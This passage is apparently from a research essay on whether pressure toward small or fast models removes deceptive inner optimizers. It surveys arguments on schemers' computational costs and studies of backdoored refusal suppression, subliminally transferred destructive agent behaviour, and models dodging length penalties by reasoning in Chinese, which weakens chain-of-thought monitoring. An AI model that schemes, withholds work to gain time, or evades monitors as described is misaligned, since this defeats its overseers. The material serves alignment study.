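Raventós and colleagues' experiments come closest to showing a mismatch. Networks trained on large pools of tasks had a higher training loss than they could have reached, but did better on new tasks. They were still predicting targets as accurately as they could, as if the tasks came from a wider range than the pool contained. An experiment that tested the further claim would resemble the maze with red doors. It would train a network on tasks where two objectives always agree, find the part that represents the objective, and then separate the two objectives to see which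 one the network's search optimizes.

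## What would an answer mean for training that rewards small or fast models?

Developers already train models to be small or fast, mostly because running them is expensive. Whether this also makes models safer depends on what the training penalizes. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length to favour inner optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them.

They also called a time penalty "a double-edged sword". It may make inner optimizers rarer, but any that remain are more likely to pursue a substitute that is easier to compute than the intended goal, as Wei Dai's imagined circuit pursues food instead of fitness. In Christiano's terms, penalizing computation may work against downstream inner optimizers while favouring upstream ones.

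### What each technique reduces

A trained network has fixed weights, so it corresponds to a particular circuit. The common ways of making models cheaper affect that circuit differently.

| Technique | Effect on description length | Effect on circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning: deleting weights, neurons or layers after training | Shorter | Smaller |
| Sparse training: holding most weights at zero during training | Shorter | Smaller |
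| Quantization: storing each weight with fewer bits | Shorter | Smaller, if the arithmetic uses the shorter numbers |
| Distillation: training a student model on a teacher model's outputs | Shorter only if the student is smaller | Smaller only if the student is smaller |
| Early exit: letting a network answer from one of its earlier layers | About the same | About the same |
| Length penalty: rewarding shorter written reasoning | The same | Smaller only if the longest allowed reasoning gets shorter |

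Early exit and length penalties reduce the computation that a model does on a typical input, but they don't remove any of its parts. A length penalty means fewer passes through the network, each as large as before.

### Why ordinary training stays far from the minimum

None of these techniques searches for the smallest circuit. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can reach a solution only if a path of mostly improving steps leads there. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. There may be no such path to a much smaller circuit with a different structure.

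Training also leaves models much less efficient than they could be. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks. One version wrote an average of 6,613 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem and got 45.7% right. With a length penalty added to the same rewards, the model wrote 4,367 tokens and got 46.5% right, so about a third of the original length was not needed for this accuracy.

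Slack above the minimum circuit size matters because even 50 extra gates leave room for a 50-gate trigger. A network that could lose a third of its computation without performing worse has room for far more.

### Maximum and average computation

In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), written under Hubinger's mentorship, Paul Colognese argued for penalizing computation. He distinguished a limit on the computation a program can use on any one input from a penalty on the average it uses across the training inputs.

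Suppose nine tasks in ten take 20 steps and the tenth takes 100. A program that only does the tasks uses 28 steps on average. A second program does the same tasks but spends 30 extra steps on each 20-step task planning an escape. Its maximum is still 100, so a limit of 100 steps has no effect on it, but its average rises to 55. Colognese therefore preferred to penalize the average.

Colognese's argument covers any computation that doesn't improve performance, whether or not the program uses it to plan deception. It doesn't cover the harder case of an optimizer that scores every possible answer by how well that answer serves the optimizer's own goal. In training, this scoring produces the right answers, so none of it is wasted.

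A Boolean circuit has no separate average, because all its gates are present for every input. Its size is more like a maximum.

Colognese suggested several ways to apply the pressure:

- Train a small network, and replace it with a slightly larger one until the performance is good enough. This limits the maximum, but every new size needs its own training.
- Let a network read its own output and run again, and either raise the number of runs slowly or penalize the average number.
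- Attach an output to each layer, and reward the network for answering early.

Each extra run of a big network adds a lot of computation. If one more run provides enough for both the task and some scheming, training may never try a budget that fits only the task. A network that was already deceptive could also withhold a key part of the solution to get more time.

### How much computation does scheming take?

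The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this extra computation in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. He uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training to gain power later, which makes it a kind of downstream inner optimizer. A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its goal and keep checking whether it is time to act. It may also sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, and hiding the sabotage takes further effort.

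Carlsmith thought deciding to perform well might be easy. Checking for an opportunity could be much harder if developers keep setting traps, just as planning a theft is hard when the police watch everyone and stage fake opportunities.

Carlsmith made a rough estimate by imagining a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a schemer uses ten of those steps to decide to perform well, that is about 0.1% of the computation. But a schemer can have a simpler goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to perform well. Carlsmith guessed that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million of a model's trillion parameters, so the simpler goal saves no more than 0.0001% of them.

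Carlsmith concluded that the penalty for the extra reasoning is probably larger than the benefit of the simpler goal. But the two are percentages of different things, and nobody knows their relative effect on gradient descent. Carlsmith also thought both effects could "easily be in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training.

Calculations for real models have since given Carlsmith's 10,000 steps some support. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function without being vastly larger than the network. Finding that circuit is probably intractable, so they calculated upper bounds from the networks themselves. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

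Ten steps would be between 0.09% and 0.22% of those totals. Each step here is a single operation such as an addition, though, and deciding to scheme would surely take more than ten of those. But a model might do this reasoning in parallel with useful work and add no depth, which is how the six-gate majority circuit hides its trigger.

This depth also limits how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that it has grown slowly in models with public weights. It could grow enormously in designs that pass hidden states, rather than words, from one pass to the next. A length penalty doesn't change their measure, because it reduces the number of written tokens, not the depth of computation between them.

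Memory could further reduce the computation that scheming requires. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that a deceptive model could store what it has worked out about the training objective and look it up when needed. Carlsmith replied that a stored conclusion takes up space, as a goal does. If "do well in training" is stored and drives good behaviour by itself, gradient descent might also discard the goal that led to it. It is harder to store whether the model has an opportunity to defect, since the answer can change.

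### Fast programs that fail on new inputs

*Musings on the Speed Prior* raises the more basic concern that pressure for speed encourages shortcuts. Suppose a program must predict the motion of spheres bouncing inside a cube, and in training each sphere hits only its near neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair for collisions. With 1,000 spheres, that takes 499,500 checks, while checking only ten neighbours per sphere takes about 5,000. Pressure for speed favours the second method, which fails once the spheres mix.

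Hubinger replied to this worry that a small circuit would still handle collisions at new positions within a region, and that training on well-mixed spheres would remove the shortcut. But training data can't cover every situation, and rare situations are where a developer would most want the general rule.

A strong penalty on depth is worse because it can favour a lookup table. A full table for 40-bit inputs has about a trillion rows, but a circuit can compare the input with every row at once and merge the results in pairs, so its depth is only about 47. If a task's general solution needs more sequential steps than that, minimizing depth alone favours the table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit circuit size in their definition for this reason.

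One of Hubinger's readers objected that a simple rule can still beat the table. For example, a program can tell whether a number is odd by reading only its last bit. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks are rarely so shallow. The reader then proposed penalizing wire length in three-dimensional space, which would make huge tables slow. Hubinger thought this was basically a penalty on circuit size.

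### Why a small circuit is also fairly simple

Limiting circuit size rules out the trillion-row table unless its answers follow a pattern. With 100 input bits and 1,000 gates, each gate takes about 24 bits to describe, two for its type and 11 for each of its two inputs. The whole circuit takes about 24,000 bits, so penalizing gates partly penalizes description length.

Circuit size can also serve as a prior on its own. For a fixed number of inputs, only finitely many circuits have any given number of gates, so one can give each circuit a positive weight that shrinks fast enough with size for the total to stay finite. Running time alone doesn't work, because a program that stops within ten steps can contain any amount of code that never runs, so there are infinitely many such programs. A prior based on running time therefore needs an added penalty for program length, and someone has to choose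 how large that penalty is.

Hubinger preferred circuit size as a form of speed prior because it doesn't require this choice. But he saw no particular reason to think the balance it strikes is the one that prevents deception.

### Double descent

Experiments on double descent suggest that choosing the smallest network that fits the training data could hurt performance on new data. As networks get larger, performance on new data first improves, then gets worse, then improves again. It is worst at about the size where a network can just fit all its training data.

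*Musings on the Speed Prior* replies that this needn't apply to depth. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so developers could penalize depth heavily without losing much performance. A commenter added that the double descent experiments vary width, which barely affects speed if all the neurons in a layer work in parallel.

These replies help with depth but not with circuit size, because every added neuron needs gates. Carlsmith also mentions Rohin Shah's reply that current language models don't fit all their training data, so they aren't at that point on the curve. The experiments also show only what gradient descent finds at each size, and the smallest possible circuit might generalize better or worse.

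### Sparse networks and pruning

There is very little direct evidence on whether compression removes inner optimizers. No study covered here compressed a model known to contain one. Researchers have instead tracked simpler things, such as implanted triggers, preferences and suppressed abilities.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest part of each network that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

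Deleting a neuron meant freezing it at its average value, a rough version of replacing a constant gate. Deleting everything outside the small part left performance on the task almost unchanged, while deleting only the small part ruined it.

One circuit estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that long lists would dilute the signal, and the full network did fail on them. Sparsity made this mistake easier to predict but didn't cause it, since ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

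*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and reports that people can make sense of many of the remaining weights one at a time. This benefit differs from the one Christiano had in mind, because the pressure doesn't rule out a bad goal but might make one easier to find. However, sparse networks are less capable for their size and very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable.

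Pruning an ordinary network takes less compute. *ToxScreen* (2026) implanted hidden behaviours in language models and then pruned the models. The hope was that a hidden behaviour would occupy a smaller part of the network than general ability. One behaviour, suppressing refusals of harmful requests, worked about 21% of the time before pruning. Removing half the attention heads cut this to about 10%, and removing half of another kind of layer cut it to about 7%.

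The models also lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Another implanted behaviour, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, fell from 46% to about 26% while the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. Pruning had simply damaged the model, which kept a little under 60% of both the implanted behaviour and its MMLU score above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

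The constant-gate proof suggests a more selective method of removing whatever never varies on trusted inputs. *ToxScreen* instead removed weights chosen by size or at random, or removed whole components.

### What distillation leaves behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a case where distillation does remove some of what a model has learned. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. A little further training on Korean text brought the ability back. When they trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the suppressed model, the new network learned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model had. In some cases it was almost as slow as a model that had never seen the language.

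The student was the same size as the teacher, so starting afresh explains this result and pressure to be small doesn't. In another test, the researchers trained two networks to match the outputs of a model that knew no Korean, starting one from random weights and the other from the model that knew both languages. Both matched almost perfectly, but the second relearned Korean much faster. Gradient descent had left the unused ability in place, whereas a minimal circuit would have had no room for it.

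Other traits survive distillation. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a preference generates data unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers, and a student trained on that data picks up the preference. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it strong in one model, weaker in another and almost absent in a third.

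In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more dangerous trait. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, had it carry out safe tasks, and threw out every record that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs that differed only in their random seed. The bias also passed between models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, in both directions. On average, students from a different model family than their teacher also chose destructive actions more often than their original model did.

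In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one 32-billion-parameter teacher to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them. They then had both teachers answer ordinary science questions and trained students on the correct answers. The students had 7 or 8 billion parameters and started from different models than their teachers.

In later scenarios that set a business goal against human safety, one student avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. With a different pair of teachers, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

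The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of the positions in the answers. Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap from 28 points to 20 in one student and from 23 to 10 in another.

This helps to explain why distillation removed the Korean but not the dispositions. The suppressed model output almost no Korean, so a new student had little to copy. The teachers' dispositions affected their choice of words, so a student that imitated those words also copied some of the dispositions. Similarly, a minimal circuit trained to match a teacher exactly would have to reproduce whatever affects the training outputs, but could omit the rest.

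Pressure to keep changes to the student's weights simple can even strengthen the transfer. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training could change all the weights freely, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When training could make only the simplest kind of change to each weight matrix, the student did so 87% of the time. Penalties on the size of the changes also strengthened the transfer.

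For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, this simplest change takes 8,000 numbers to describe instead of 16 million, but the changed network does exactly as much arithmetic as before. The result shows that "simpler" training doesn't necessarily filter out unwanted traits, although a preference for cats isn't an inner optimizer.

### Shorter reasoning

Length penalties raise a different concern, because developers read a model's written reasoning to check for misbehaviour. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied three kinds of length pressure to three models, for 15 combinations. In 11 of them, the reasoning became less useful for predicting how the model would answer related questions, mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent.

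The researchers also tested whether a monitor could detect from the reasoning that something had influenced the answer. When the influence was the user's own opinions, the monitor did about as well as before, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The trained models were also no more likely to flatter users. When the influence was a misleading hint in a medical question, detection got much worse under the tightest budget, and one model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 (higher is better). That model's reasoning often still mentioned the hint, but only as support for a conclusion supposedly reached on other grounds.

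Lewis-Lim and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitoring, and the models learned to evade the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the word counter presumably missed most of them. Training with a penalty reduces whatever the penalty measures, which may not be the computation developers care about.

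### What a developer could conclude

Suppose someone proved that no minimal circuit contains a downstream inner optimizer. A developer still couldn't conclude that a pruned or distilled network is safe, because it isn't minimal. The proof would be useful in practice only if it extended to nearly minimal circuits. Developers would then have a reason to measure how much larger their models are than the minimal circuit, and to reduce the excess. They would also have a reason to penalize computation rather than description length, since the proof would cover only circuit size.

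Developers would still need to test for upstream goals, which the proof wouldn't cover. They would also need to repeat their safety tests after compression, because compression can delete a safeguard as easily as a trigger.

A proof that some minimal circuit contains a downstream inner optimizer would mean that small size alone can't guarantee a model is free of one. It wouldn't show that compression makes scheming more likely, because one counterexample doesn't measure how often larger models scheme. The next step for developers would depend on how the counterexample worked. If the optimizer came from a learner inside the circuit, as in Hubinger's argument, they could look for ways to make that inner search safer. If it arose without any inner learning, Christiano's original intuition would be wrong, and the case for penalizing computation would be much weaker.

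Hubinger, who had argued that minimal circuits can be deceptive, still thought in 2022 that a stronger preference for speed would probably make models safer overall, though perhaps less competitive. Colognese advised developers to check for deception as thoroughly as they could before penalizing computation in the hope of catching what the checks had missed. The checks would also make the penalty more effective, because a deceptive model would need extra computation to evade them.
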